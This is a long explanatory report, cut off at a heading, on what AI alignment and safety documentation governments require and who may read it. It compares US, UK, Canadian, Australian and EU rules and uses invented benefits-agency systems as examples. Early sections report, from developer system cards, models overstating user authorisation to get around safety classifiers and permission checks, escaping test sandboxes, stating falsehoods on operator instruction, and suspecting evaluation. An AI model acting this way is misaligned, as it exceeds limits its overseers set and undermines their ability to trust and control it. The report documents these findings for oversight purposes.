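# Requiring governments to publish alignment and safety documentation for their AI systems: benefits, limits and disclosure risks

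## What alignment documentation contains

Alignment documentation is the written record of how an AI system should behave, how its developers made it behave that way, how they tested it, and what went wrong. Governments need these records because they use AI to answer questions from the public, sort applications and choose cases for investigation. Some records come from the companies that build the systems and others from the agencies that run them. Some of this documentation is already compulsory. British government departments must publish a short entry on each algorithmic tool within a defined scope, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. In the United States, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the White House budget director (Vought, 2025), directs federal agencies to request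 a set of documents from anyone who sells them a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text.

### Alignment in a public agency

An AI system's alignment is the degree to which it does what its legitimate overseers intend, within the law and the limits they have set. The term is hardly needed for ordinary software, because a programmer writes out its behaviour line by line. Developers train modern AI models on examples and feedback instead, so they have to test the models to find out how they behave.

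A model can be misaligned even when it is trying to do what the user asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, reports rare cases, caught by internal monitoring, in which the model worked around safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. The behaviour was still misaligned because it went past limits that the overseers had set. Developers also do not treat alignment as a solved problem. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company cannot yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it uses monitoring and sandboxes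 (sealed-off computing environments).

A public agency answers to more overseers than a company does, and they can want different things. At a benefits agency, a claimant wants money, a manager may want fewer claims, and the statute entitles the claimant to a definite sum. A system that talked people out of valid claims would please that manager but still be misaligned, because the manager's authority comes from the statute. Governments also add their own limits. The executive order behind Vought's memorandum requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to the Anthropic card, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow operators' instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. A benefits agency should care more about that result than about any coding score, because a model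 that makes false statements on its operator's instructions can break the law that binds the operator.

The examples that follow use two invented systems at an invented national benefits agency. The benefits chatbot runs on a language model that the agency rents from a vendor. Claimants ask it whether they qualify, what evidence to send and whether they must report a change in their circumstances. The agency's own statisticians built the fraud-risk model and trained it on past claims and the results of past investigations. It gives every new claim a score from 0 to 100, and claims above a threshold go to an officer, who can hold the payment while checking. The British guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), gives similar tools as examples of what departments should record: a machine-learning score that helps to determine eligibility for benefits, and a council chatbot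 that directs the public to the right web page.

### What developers write

The model specification is the developer's written rules for a model's behaviour; Anthropic calls its own a constitution. It covers matters such as what the model should refuse and whose instructions prevail when they conflict. It records what the developer intended, which may differ from how the model behaves. Anthropic reports that it trained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 toward the values in its constitution, but testing is needed to establish how closely they match those values. The invented fraud-risk model has no constitution because it takes no instructions and holds no conversations. The nearest equivalent is the statisticians' definition of what the score predicts. "Fraud" could mean a conviction, an officer's finding or an overpayment, and each definition would produce a different model.

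Developers also write an acceptable use policy, which binds the customer rather than the model.

A model card or system card is the developer's summary of training, intended uses, test results, risks and safeguards. A buyer's first questions are what the product is and what faults its developer knows about, and the card covers both. Cards can describe a model, a whole system or a dataset, and Vought remarks that vendors seldom produce all three. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026, one of the longer ones, runs to more than 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas: catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, the safety of the model when it acts as an agent, alignment, the model's own welfare, and capabilities. It has only about a paragraph on training data, which mentions public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models.

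Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but the card includes unfavourable findings. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also reported that the model gave undesirable answers to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Other passages are judgements that readers can dispute. When the successor models came out in November, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the company's conclusions on biological risk but rejected its decision that the new model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times. METR had made that estimate for a different internal model, so it is only suggestive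 evidence about the new one.

Cards also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) corrected the health-test scores in its card for GPT-6 Astra after finding that it had misconfigured the test. A week later, it added an appendix on a new line of always-on agents that run on the same model. An agency that filed the card on the day of purchase would now have the wrong health-test scores.

The summary is supported by evaluation reports, which the developer, the agency or an outside tester can write. Each report should contain the method, the test items (the specific questions or cases), the pass mark, the results and the exact configuration tested. The results cover only how that version did on that test, which is easy to miss when they are quoted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports one such result. Anthropic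 put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them impossible to solve without escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Someone who saw only "3.1%" might mistake it for the rate at which the model escapes during ordinary work, which the test did not measure. Anthropic also found that the new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated, and it concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

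A safety case goes beyond reporting results to make a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release. At each stage, the company asks whether all the protections together are enough, given what the model can do and what it can access. An agency can write a safety case too. For the invented fraud-risk model, the main conclusion might be that the score will not cause honest people to lose income. The agency would need separate evidence for each supporting point, which would be that the score ranks claims better than chance in every region, that officers do overrule it, and that payment continues until an officer has read the file. If the agency has never counted how often officers overrule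 the score, readers of the safety case can see that this evidence is missing, which they could not see from a list of test scores.

### What agencies write

A register entry is an agency's public description of one tool, including what it is for and who answers for it. The British version has two tiers. The first describes the tool to the general public in a few sentences. The second is longer and meant for journalists, civil society groups and other public bodies. It covers ownership, the reasons for using the tool, its place in the decision process, its technical make-up, and risks. The technical part has separate blocks for the tool, each model inside it and the data behind each model. RTA's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard getting ready for adoption at scale* (2024) explained that this layout follows industry practice on model and dataset cards. After a lead official gathers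 the material from colleagues and suppliers, most teams need three to five hours to write the entry, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance. A central team then checks that the language is clear and the applicable fields are filled in. The same guidance warns that this check does not provide assurance of the tool itself, so being on the register is not evidence that a tool works.

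*GOV.UK Chat*, published on 7 October 2025 by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is an entry for a chatbot that uses the government's web guidance to answer questions. The chatbot was then in a four-week trial for up to 2,000 users. The entry describes a search step that picks relevant passages from about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, which the team has split into roughly 700,000 pieces. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that the government does not train, then writes an answer from those passages. Another model pass checks the answer for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees it. A filter rejects questions that contain a phone number, an email address or a card number.

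The entry has much less detail on performance. DSIT names its measures, including factual precision (how much of an answer is right) and factual recall (how much of the right answer is there), which a language model scores. Staff also grade the chatbot's answers by hand and test it with hostile inputs. The entry gives no scores, and it describes the current version as "beating industry standards" without naming a standard or giving a figure. The team keeps the test questions and their ideal answers private. Readers can learn roughly how DSIT tests the chatbot, but not how often it is wrong.

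The entry also shows how the public document relates to the agency's other documents, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user writes to it. The deployer writes this prompt, sometimes on top of the vendor's own, and it is the most direct evidence of what an agency told its chatbot to do. DSIT paraphrases one instruction, to answer only from GOV.UK content and ignore earlier training data, but does not print the text. Vought lists system prompts among the optional items that an agency may request from a vendor if the basic documents leave it in doubt. Yet prompts measurably change a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its own website's prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and over longer conversations.

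An impact assessment is the agency's analysis of whom a system may affect, how it may harm them and what the agency will do about it. In the British guidance's example of an imaginary school-admissions tool, the council links to two assessments, one on data protection and one on equality. DSIT lists three items for GOV.UK Chat by name and month: a data protection assessment, a government security framework and an IT health check. Only the data protection assessment is about effects on people rather than the security of the system, and the entry does not link to it.

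Incident logs are the least visible kind of documentation. Whoever runs a system keeps a dated list of what failed, whom it affected, the cause and the repair, which shows how the system has behaved outside the tests. The Anthropic card includes a little of this information. In one episode, the model exploited a flaw in an external tester's sandbox to read files outside it, and the company rated the incident as low in severity. The GOV.UK Chat entry has fields for risks and mitigations but none for incidents. In the United States, Vought's memorandum requires agencies to set up a way for staff to report outputs that break the truthfulness or neutrality rules. It also requires vendors to offer a feedback channel, which can be a general inbox. These reports could be used to compile a log, but the memorandum does not require anyone to do so.

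### Model, system and use

Government use of AI has three layers: the vendor's model, the system that the agency configures around it, and the use of that system in a particular decision, such as whether to pay someone a benefit. Official documents make similar distinctions. Vought tells agencies to look at a vendor's risk management at the model, system or application level, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* separates protections inside the model, such as safety training, from those in the product around it, such as limits on network access.

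Evidence about a model may not hold for a system that contains it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but respond differently to the same biology question because one has stricter safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a sister model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, but that is not the rate a customer would see with those safeguards in place. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, Anthropic serves an answer from a different model. Tests of Fable 5.2 would therefore provide little information about that answer. Resellers can also add filters, prompts and further training of their own. The vendor's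 card for the model under the invented benefits chatbot would not show whether the chatbot gets the savings limit right, because the vendor never saw the agency's prompt or its guidance pages.

The difference between a system and its use is just as easy to miss. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance gives the example of software that turns images of handwriting into text. A department that uses it to digitise an archive does not need a register entry, but may well need one if it uses the same software to read paper application forms, because poor performance on some people's handwriting could cause their applications to fail.

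The same point applies to the invented fraud-risk model. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so 86% of the flagged claims are honest. If a flag means that an officer spends ten minutes with the file, the honest claimants may never notice. If a flag stops payment until claimants prove their case, the agency cuts off the income of 4,950 honest people. The model's card, error rates and test results are the same in both cases, so only a document about its use, such as an impact assessment or a safety case, would reveal the difference.

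The two invented systems would have the following documents.

| Document | Layer | Benefits chatbot (invented) | Fraud-risk model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model specification | Model | The vendor's rules for its model | The statisticians' definition of what the score predicts |
| System prompt | System | The agency's instructions, such as "never promise an award" | None |
| Model or system card | Model, sometimes system | The vendor's card | The agency's own card, with training data and error rates |
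| Evaluation report | Any | Answers marked against ideal answers | Scores compared with the outcomes of past claims |
| Impact assessment | Use | Who loses money through wrong advice | Who gets wrongly flagged, and what a held payment does to them |
| Incident log | System and use | Wrong answers, successful attacks | Wrongful holds, successful appeals, data faults |
| Safety case | Use | Why a wrong answer is unlikely to cost a claimant money | Why a high score alone cannot stop a payment |
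| Register entry | System and use | One entry, naming the vendor and the model | One entry, describing the score and the officer's role |

### Who may read them

Each of these documents can be shared widely or narrowly, and some stay with the agency alone. Under Vought's memorandum, vendors give their cards and policies to the purchasing agency, but it does not tell the agency to publish them. It also advises against compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data, such as model weights, even to the agency.

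Under restricted disclosure, named readers such as auditors, courts or legislators get the full documents, but the public does not. Anthropic's card links to the company's August 2026 risk report under a file name that begins with "Redacted", which implies that a fuller version exists. Withholding that version from the public counts as restricted disclosure only if an outside overseer has the right to read it.

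Open documentation is documentation anyone may read, such as the card and the GOV.UK Chat entry. A document can be partly open and partly closed. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance recommends publishing an entry with some fields redacted, and briefly explaining why, rather than publishing no entry. If nothing can be published safely, it still recommends that the agency fill in the record and keep it, because writing it makes the team think through the risks. Evaluations can be partly published too. The benefits agency could publish the method, pass mark and results of its chatbot tests but withhold the questions. This would make them a held-out test, meaning that the people or systems being tested have not seen the questions. For the fraud-risk model, the agency could publish the error rates and the officer's role, and show the threshold and the list of inputs only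 to an auditor.

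## Which rules require documentation, and who may read it

Documentation rules differ most in who may read the documents. A system that scores benefit claims could have a published impact assessment in Canada and a short public entry in Britain. In the United States, its impact assessment might stay inside the agency. The rules also differ in which systems they cover and in what happens to an agency or vendor that ignores them.

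Two 2025 memoranda from the White House budget office apply to American federal agencies. M-26-04 covers buying language models, and M-25-21 covers using AI of any kind.

### What American agencies must request from vendors

Vought issued M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 to carry out an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two principles. Truth-seeking requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Agencies collect documents under M-26-04 to check a model against these two principles, which is a narrower purpose than finding out whether the model is safe or does its job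 well.

The memorandum covers every language model that an agency procures, however the agency uses it. Each new solicitation must include contract terms on the two principles. Agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one.

An agency must always request at least four items: the acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user resources such as tutorials and developer guides; and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Only the card is likely to contain test results. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish cards for their models, so an agency that requests only the minimum for those models gets little that the public cannot read.

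An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that models which face the public may need the extra documents. The enhanced list covers:

- Training and configuration. This includes steps that affect how factual the outputs are, the system-level prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) for bias. The agency can also ask which training or development took place outside the United States, and what the vendor changed to satisfy a foreign regulator.
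- Evaluations. The vendor can supply the results and method of its bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also supply benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy, sometimes in several languages.
- Controls for the customer, such as the ability to add instructions to the vendor's system prompt, tools for comparing models, and features that make a model cite its sources.
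- Changes by resellers. A vendor that did not develop the model can list the filters, prompts and further training it has added.

For the invented benefits chatbot, the reseller item could matter a great deal, because a reseller's filter might block a legitimate question about disability and the developer's card would not mention it. Even with everything on both lists, the agency could still lack an incident log, a safety case and any test of whether the chatbot gets the savings limit right, and it would have to produce that evidence itself.

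The information an agency receives also depends on the seller. Agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators, and then they get only what the original developer is willing to pass on. Vought lets the amount of information vary with the vendor's place in the supply chain, provided that the agency has enough to judge compliance. He advises against compelling vendors to disclose sensitive data such as model weights. Agencies lose little by following this advice, since they can check truthfulness and neutrality by testing outputs. System prompts are also sensitive, but the enhanced list includes them.

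The duties are looser for models that agencies build. An agency must consider whether to apply the memorandum to its own language model. Its documentation should explain at least how the agency trained and evaluated the model, whether it repeats the evaluations, which controls it built in, and how the developers use feedback. The memorandum would not cover the invented fraud-risk model, because that is not a language model and the memorandum covers other kinds of AI only when an agency buys them.

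M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems (broadly, those used for intelligence, military command and weapons), although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. The mandatory terms also do not cover models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, but agencies should still check these models against the principles before use. The memo places no requirements on a contractor's use of AI for its own paperwork.

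The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the vendor's documents. A journalist could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a vendor would probably claim that exemption for anything it had not already published.

Agencies enforce the documentation terms through the contract. They should mark these terms as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027, two years after its issue, unless the budget director extends it, so a contract signed in 2026 could easily outlast it.

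### The purchasing clause of 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, has since written its own clause for language models. A March 2026 draft would have required vendors to disclose how they trained their models and the models' limitations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). Industry objected that the draft was too broad. By June, GSA had exempted trade secrets from the documentation requirements, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

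GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it moved away from the executive order. The June draft would have required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and forbidden vendors to introduce bias through training data or system prompts. The final version instead requires vendors to use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. M-26-04 remains in force, so an agency that buys through GSA may need to add its own neutrality terms.

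The clause gives the government more information about changes and failures. A vendor must report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model perform worse within seven days, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. It also has 72 hours to report a security incident that may affect government data, and must then give daily updates until it has resolved the incident, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. An agency could build much of an incident log from these notices. But a vendor might not have to report an error in the documents themselves, such as the wrong health-test scores in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, because the model itself had not got worse.

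Vendors must also disclose whether they have modified a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, a disclosure that M-26-04 leaves optional. If a system works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents, the vendor must give the government a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail. MeriTalk notes that the summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning. For the benefits chatbot, the audit trail could show which guidance page the model retrieved before it gave a claimant the wrong answer.

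Under GSA's terms, the government may supplement vendors' reports with its own automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It may also suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. If the government ends a contract for cause, however, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order, according to FedScoop.

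The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October 2026, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data directly. It does not apply if the model is incidental to the product. As under M-26-04, the documentation goes to the government, and the contracting officer receives the notices of violations. GSA can withdraw the clause, which it issued as a deviation from its regulations, and plans a formal rule with a public comment period.

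### What American agencies must write about their own use

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), dated 3 April 2025, applies to AI that agencies use, whether they built it or bought it. It requires each agency to inventory its AI uses at least once a year, send the inventory to the budget office and post a public version on its website. The inventory is based on a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, while M-26-04 is based on an executive order. Every two years until 2036, agencies must also publish a plan for complying with M-25-21.

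Further duties apply to high-impact AI, which is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Vought lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, from controlling traffic to assessing the risk that a foreign visitor poses. The list includes detecting fraud against government services, so the invented fraud-risk model would be presumed high-impact. The agency could argue that the score is not a principal basis for holding a payment because an officer reads the file first. That review alone would not settle the matter, since a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If the agency still decided that its model was not high-impact, it would have to document the decision and publish a summary with its reasons.

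Before it deploys a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real conditions. If the vendor will not share the code or the model, staff can send the system queries and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The agency must also write an impact assessment, which covers:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process;
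- the quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose;
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations;
- the costs and savings;
- the schedule for reassessment;
- the comments of an independent reviewer;
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The reviewer can work for the same agency but must not have helped to develop the system. After deployment, the agency has to keep monitoring it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and to appeal, and users and the public must be able to comment on the system.

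The public can read an agency's inventory, but the agency does not have to publish the impact assessment. The public can also read summaries of the agency's waivers and of its determinations that a system presumed to be high-impact is not. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system after finding, in writing, that the requirement would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. An agency with no waivers or determinations in force must state that publicly, so outsiders can tell whether it had none or failed to publish them.

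Small pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible. This exemption makes it harder to find out how a system behaved before its full launch. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both the inventory and the high-impact duties, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. The Defense Department does not have to inventory individual uses, but the high-impact duties apply to its systems that are not national security systems.

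Agencies had until April 2026 to document the minimum practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. This sanction is stronger than anything in M-26-04, but its weakness is that agencies judge their own compliance. The budget office can ask to see the record, but Vought writes that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. If a non-compliant model had held up a claimant's payment, the claimant could not use the memorandum to have the model switched off.

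M-25-21 requires more disclosure of code than of assessments. Agencies must share their custom-developed AI code, including models and weights, with one another, and where practicable they must release AI code to the public as open source. They can withhold it if the law or a contract forbids release, or if release would create an identifiable risk to national security, privacy, public safety or an agency's own programmes. The benefits agency would probably cite the risk to its programmes as grounds for withholding its fraud-risk model.

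The two memoranda set nearly opposite documentation requirements for the hypothetical systems. The chatbot's vendor would have to supply documents under M-26-04, but the chatbot might not need an impact assessment if no decision is based on its answers. The fraud-risk model would need an impact assessment but no M-26-04 documents. A claimant could read little about either system beyond an inventory entry.

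### The British register

Britain requires only one document, a register entry that the public can read. The government made entries compulsory for departments on 6 February 2024 and set out the details that December in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The first phase covered the tax authority and sixteen ministerial departments, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. The second covers the remaining departments and those arm's-length bodies that serve the public directly. The standard is only recommended for councils, police forces and the rest of the public sector, although the government intends to extend the requirement.

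A department needs an entry for any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences a decision that affects people. The influence test is easier to meet than the American "principal basis" test. A tool can meet it by sorting or scoring cases within a longer process. In the policy's example, software that rates a case's complexity and picks a caseworker would need an entry if the choice of caseworker could affect the decision. Software that summarises consultation responses for officials needs one too. The British term "algorithmic tool" also covers statistical models and other complex algorithms, whereas M-25-21 leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. Both invented systems would therefore need entries.

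Departments must publish entries for pilots as well as finished tools, and update an entry when they retire the tool. They don't have to publish one when a civil servant uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting, or when a model forecasts demand for a service without affecting individual cases.

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. Officials publish what they would release if someone requested the complete internal record under the Act. They remove any details they would redact, or describe them more generally. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing, though this is expected to be rare under the policy. Possible grounds for withholding information include national security, intellectual property, commercial sensitivity and the risk that people will game the tool. An official who leaves a whole field blank should state the grounds.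 Bodies not covered by the Act are also exempt from the duty to publish.

The policy warns departments that using the commercial exemption broadly would defeat the purpose of the register. It says that companies selling tools for decisions about the public should be comfortable with this level of openness. Departments should make that expectation clear when they invite bids. M-26-04 has no equivalent, because a vendor's documents stay with the agency.

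The British duty has two weaknesses. Departments do not have to publish the evidence behind an entry, such as impact assessments or test results. The policy also includes no penalty for a department that fails to publish.

### Canada, Australia and the European Union

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) cites Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as one of three notable examples of disclosure rules. The directive requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems used in decisions about individuals, and to publish information about those systems. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score puts the system at one of four impact levels. At higher levels, the department must add safeguards such as outside review and a human decision-maker. The department publishes the results, so a benefits claimant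 in Canada could read the kind of analysis that an American agency may keep private.

The directive excludes national security systems. It also applies only to administrative decisions, so a chatbot that only answers questions could fall outside it. The separate AI register is broader and lists AI uses across federal agencies, but the government still calls it a "minimum viable product", meaning an early version. If a department breaches the directive, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued it, can impose whatever measures it considers appropriate under general financial administration law.

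Australia requires much less detail about each system. Since 2024, its federal policy on responsible AI use has required most agencies to publish a transparency statement and review it every year. The statement explains why the agency uses AI, the broad kinds of use, how the agency monitors its systems and how it protects the public from harm. It does not have to describe individual systems. The defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies are exempt. A December 2025 revision added impact assessments for some uses and an internal register of uses. An Australian version of the benefits agency could truthfully report that it uses AI to support compliance work, and claimants might never learn that it scores each of them.

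The European Union has the most elaborate scheme, though agencies do not have to follow it yet. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk AI. It must describe the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, and whom the system is likely to harm. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong, including how to complain. The disclosure is restricted because the body sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

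Article 49 also requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk AI in an EU database, which the European Commission runs under Article 71. Their entries are public and include a summary of the rights assessment. But uses in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and those entries omit the summary. High-risk uses in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

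These rules would treat a tool that scores travellers at a border differently. In Britain it would normally need a public entry, perhaps with some fields blanked out. US rules would presume it to be high-impact if it assessed foreign nationals, and it would appear in the public inventory unless an exclusion applied. In the EU it would probably go into the closed part of the database. For the invented fraud-risk model, a benefits agency in the EU would probably have to put a summary of its rights assessment in the public part, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits.

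Public bodies may not use a high-risk system that its provider has not registered. Each member state decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, so fines may differ greatly between countries. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027.

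### How many countries have such rules

Only 18% of the 135 countries and jurisdictions studied by Adams and colleagues, or about 24, require disclosure of government AI systems. Researchers in each place looked for policies, laws and government initiatives between November 2023 and September 2025. Disclosure had the lowest figure of any policy area they studied, where the average was 42%, while 58% of countries had some kind of framework on AI transparency in general. The researchers also found credible evidence in 35 countries that governments had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, and more than half of those cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

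The 18% figure counts countries with a disclosure requirement, so it does not show how many governments actually disclose their systems, although one of the index's forewords describes it that way. A country can count toward the figure with either a rule written for algorithms or a broad right to government information. Besides Canada, the index highlights Colombia and the Netherlands. Colombia's Joint Directive 007, dated the last day of the study period, requires public bodies to publish each system's purpose, data and developer, and provides for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation. The Dutch example rests on a general open-government law, together with a public algorithm register and a method for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

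The index's total of about 24 countries could rise soon. The EU alone has 27 members, so the index seems not to have counted the AI Act's database as a disclosure requirement for all of them. If registration begins on schedule in December 2027, every member state will have a disclosure requirement, though it won't cover uses registered in the database's closed section.

The table sets the main rules side by side. M-25-21 takes up two rows because its inventory and its high-impact duties have different readers.

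| Rule | Required documents | Who receives them | Main exemptions | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-26-04 | Vendor's use policy, card, user guides and feedback channel; more if the agency asks | The purchasing agency | National security systems; free open-source models | Termination of the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation |
| US, GSA clause | Notices of harmful changes, violations and security incidents; summaries of recorded steps | The government as customer | Incidental and back-office uses | Suspension of the model or termination of the contract |
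| US, M-25-21 inventory | Yearly list of AI uses | The budget office; a public version for everyone | Defense Department; intelligence agencies; national security systems | No specific penalty |
| US, M-25-21 high-impact duties | Test records, impact assessment, waivers | The agency, and the budget office on request; the public gets summaries of waivers and determinations | Intelligence agencies; national security systems; certified pilots | The agency must stop using the system |
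| UK, transparency standard | Register entry for each tool | The public | Bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act; details that the Act would protect | None stated in the policy |
| Canada, directive on automated decisions | Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The public | National security systems; uses that involve no administrative decision | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board |
| Australia, policy on AI use | Transparency statement for the whole agency | The public | Defence portfolio; intelligence agencies | No specific penalty |
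| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Rights assessment and database entry | The regulator gets the assessment; the public gets the entry with a summary | Closed section for policing, migration, asylum and borders | Fines on public bodies only as far as each member state allows |

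## Public accountability and the detection of errors by outsiders

Many documentation duties would work even if only an agency, a regulator or a court read the documents. Publishing them takes more effort and carries more risk, so it needs its own justification. Supporters offer four main arguments: publication lets people contest decisions made about them, helps outsiders find errors that agencies miss, makes agencies more careful because the public will read the result, and raises trust.

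### Reasons that people can contest

The legal argument for disclosure starts from a public body's duty to give reasons to anyone its decision seriously affects, so that they can challenge mistakes. If software helped to produce the decision, those reasons must cover how the software reached its result. Otherwise the person cannot challenge that part of the reasoning, so the public body should disclose how the system works.

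The main legal authority for this view is a Dutch judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a tool for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It combined records from bodies such as the tax authority, the benefits agencies and local councils. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. A risk model gave points for each warning sign in a person's records, with more points for rarer signs. If the total passed a cut-off, the person could be named in a risk report as worth investigating. The ministry could keep the report for two years and pass it to the police on request. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about it.

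When a group of civil society organisations sued over SyRI, they described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the State described it as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between files. The court could not establish which description was correct, because the State had kept the model and its warning signs secret for fear that people would adjust their behaviour.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need. They still held that the legislation breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because too much was missing:

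- The law did not set out which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. Parliament had seen only a few examples.
- It gave no information about the type of algorithm or the method of analysis.
- Nobody outside the government could check how the inspectorate had validated the model.
- People had no right to be told that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report named them.
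- No independent body reviewed each project in advance to decide whether it needed so much data.

The court could not see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report under these conditions. It also could not rule out discrimination, and had reason to be concerned about it because the government had used SyRI only in what it called "problem districts".

The judgment strongly supports the claim that people need reasons, and extends it beyond final decisions. A risk report did not by itself cut anyone's benefit, but the court found that it significantly affected the person's private life. The same reasoning would probably cover a flag from the hypothetical fraud-risk model.

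The court's ruling gives weaker support for publication than for giving reasons. The court objected to secrecy without "further legal safeguards to compensate", so an independent reviewer with full access might be enough. It also declined to order the State to give the organisations its risk models, noting that they could use a separate procedure in the administrative courts.

Publication would not have given individual claimants the explanation they needed either. When a fraud score stops a claimant's payment, she needs to know that the score was the cause, which facts raised it and who can correct them. Only a notice addressed to her can provide this information. A register entry helps at an earlier stage, because she or her lawyer can learn from it that the agency scores claims, and so what to ask for.

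### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

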